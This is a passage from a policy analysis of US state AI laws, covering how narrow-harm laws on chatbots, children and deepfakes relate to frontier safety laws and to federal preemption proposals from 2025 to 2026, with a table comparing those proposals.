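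Headlines about catastrophic AI risks made participants more worried about catastrophe without making them less worried about immediate harms. This is some evidence against the idea that people have a fixed amount of worry to divide among the risks of AI. Participants were much more concerned about immediate harms than catastrophic ones throughout.

The result may not hold in reverse. Worry about immediate harms was already strong, so a few headlines about something else were unlikely to displace it, but worry about catastrophe was weaker and might be easier to displace. The experiments also measured opinions just after people read headlines, while crowding out in a legislature depends on what committees schedule over several months. A more relevant experiment would show voters or legislators stories about chatbots and children, then ask whether they support a frontier safety bill.

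### The patchwork complaint and federal preemption

Narrow-harm laws could also hurt frontier safety by building support for federal preemption. Hundreds of state AI laws make it easier to complain of a patchwork, and if Congress responds with a preemption statute, that statute could displace the frontier safety laws along with the rest.

The first major attempt to preempt state AI laws came in mid-2025, when Republicans in Congress tried to add a moratorium on them to the budget bill. The Senate removed it in July by a vote of 99 to 1. The White House then tried to put preemption into the annual defense bill but failed in early December, according to Axios' *What Trump could do next on state AI laws*.

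Trump then signed an executive order on December 11, 2025. It created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. It also called for a national standard that would not preempt certain kinds of state law, including those on child safety and data centers.

The order had less direct effect than its wording suggested. The Justice Department set up the task force on time and joined xAI's suit in Colorado, but the state's legislature made the suit largely moot by replacing the challenged law. By late June 2026, more than three months after the deadline, the Commerce Department still had not published its list of onerous laws, according to *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (Jung, 2026). The threat may have mattered more than the list, since Virginia's legislators held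 back without knowing which laws would be on it.

On March 20, 2026, the White House published a legislative framework that asked Congress to preempt state AI laws imposing "undue burdens". According to the law firm Proskauer, the administration wanted a statute by the end of the year. Administration officials were also lobbying against individual bills in Republican states.

On June 4, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the first detailed bipartisan proposal in the House, a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that for three years the draft would displace state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, but not laws on how people use or deploy them. Trahan's office said that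 the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws would be "federalized".

Under the June draft, large frontier developers would still have to publish safety frameworks, and state attorneys general could enforce the federal rules. The maximum penalty would be $1 million per day, far above the states' maximum penalty for a single violation. This might be an improvement for someone who cares only about the current duties, but no state could add to them for three years, while the technology changed quickly. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the draft would turn the current floor into a federal ceiling.

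In July, the Federal Trade Commission instead sought comments on a policy statement under which federal consumer protection law would preempt a law like Colorado's 2024 AI act where the two conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the commission has no power to preempt state law. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the group has contested every federal preemption move since December 2025.

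Obernolte and Trahan introduced a smaller bill, the FRONTIER Act, on July 23. It kept the audits and transparency reports for frontier developers from their June draft, according to *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). In September, Senate negotiators from both parties were working on a stronger bill. It would require developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, and it would let the government block the release of unsafe models, which no state can do. It would also override state AI laws.

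In November, Trahan proposed changing the House bill to "floor preemption", under which federal law would set a minimum and states could go further. This would resolve the most serious objection to the June draft. It would also cause disputes over which state laws are more protective than the federal one. Illinois, for example, requires an audit but lets the company redact the report it sends to officials. A federal law might require a less thorough audit but give officials the whole report, and it isn't obvious which rule protects people better.

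| Proposal | Effect on frontier safety laws | Effect on narrow-harm laws |
|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, 2025 | States could not have enforced them | Most would have met the same fate |
| Executive order, December 2025 | Risk of lawsuits and lost broadband money | The same risk, but with child safety to be spared from preemption |
| House draft, June 2026 | Federal rules replace them for three years | Rules on use survive; California loses some rules on training data and watermarks |
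| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | No new state duties on risk transparency, audits or incident reports | Protections for minors and rules for deployers and users survive |
| Senate draft, September 2026 | Federal law overrides them | Unclear, because negotiators had published no text |
| Trahan's plan, November 2026 | More protective state laws survive | Probably the same as in the July bill |

The July bill bans "new" duties, and it is not entirely clear whether the ban affects existing laws. If it covers only duties that states adopt later, the three frontier laws would remain as they are, but California could not start requiring developers to report escaped AI agents when nobody is hurt.

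Congress has passed none of these proposals as of early December 2026, and the three frontier safety laws still stand. The House bills will expire when the current Congress ends in January, so sponsors will have to reintroduce them. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Klaassen, Klonick and Smith, 2026) notes that Democrats will then control both chambers. Democratic control makes floor preemption more likely to pass the House, but Trump could veto it.

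### Whether narrow-harm laws drive preemption

Most of the state AI laws that critics call a patchwork are narrow-harm laws. In November 2025, Trump demanded one federal standard "instead of a patchwork of 50 State Regulatory Regimes". Three frontier safety laws with almost the same wording would not fit that description. Engine, an advocacy group for startups, also uses the word "patchwork", and its account of the 2026 sessions focuses on chatbots, children and high-risk uses of AI.

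However, the proposals in Congress do not target the laws that differ most from state to state. The June draft would have displaced three frontier laws that a company can follow with largely the same documents, while leaving in place the many different rules on chatbots, insurers and deepfakes. That choice makes more sense if legislators are mainly concerned with who regulates the developers of advanced models than if they mainly want to reduce the number of conflicting rules.

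The White House memo on Utah does not mention conflicts between states, which also suggests that the administration would probably have opposed state frontier laws even if no state had passed a deepfake law. It would, however, have needed a different public argument. If states had passed fewer AI laws, a few undecided members of Congress might have decided that a national standard could wait. But narrow-harm laws have probably affected preemption less than the constant talk of a patchwork suggests.

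### The coalition against the moratorium

Narrow-harm laws also gave many politicians a reason to defend the states' power to regulate AI. Seventeen Republican governors opposed the moratorium in 2025, according to News Channel Nebraska's *Nebraska’s Pillen among 17 Republican governors to oppose congressional AI moratorium* (2025). They included the governors of Utah and Tennessee, where the White House intervened against frontier bills less than a year later.

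Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, whose state had enacted the ELVIS Act to protect singers' voices, led the amendment that removed the moratorium. She had briefly agreed to a deal that would have kept the moratorium but protected state laws on children and online safety, according to the Omaha Daily Record. When she abandoned the deal, the moratorium lost almost all its remaining support.

No state had a frontier safety law at the time, so Blackburn was defending narrow-harm laws. Less than three months later, Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53, which the state probably could not have enforced under the moratorium. The vote is the best evidence that narrow-harm laws can help frontier safety, although they were not the only reason for it. Some governors objected to Congress taking power from the states, and AI safety groups opposed preemption for their own reasons.

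The vote of 99 to 1 also makes the coalition look firmer than it was. Cruz later negotiated another bill that would override state laws. Blackburn released her own 291-page draft of a federal law in March 2026, and a month later she called for "one rulebook for AI" that protects children and creators, according to the Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn's *Blackburn Announces Growing Momentum for TRUMP AMERICA AI Act* (2026). She had opposed preemption that offered nothing in return, but she was willing to back a federal law that protected the groups she cared about.

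Supporters of preemption can therefore divide the coalition by exempting popular narrow-harm laws. The executive order proposed to exempt child safety laws, and both House bills would preserve many rules on how companies and individuals use AI. A parents' group confident that its state's chatbot law will survive has less reason to fight for audits of frontier developers. Support for narrow-harm laws helped defeat a broad ban on state AI laws, but it could do little to stop a ban limited to frontier safety laws.

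The dispute over Utah's HB 286 may have made such offers less persuasive. An opinion article in the Deseret News (2026) accused the White House of breaking its promise not to oppose child safety rules by attacking the bill. ParentsRISE!, a group that includes parents who lost children to online harms, wrote to Utah's leaders to defend the bill as "the bare minimum". Its members wanted AI companies to publish safety plans and report incidents, and they did not think a law that also covered catastrophic risk competed with protecting children.
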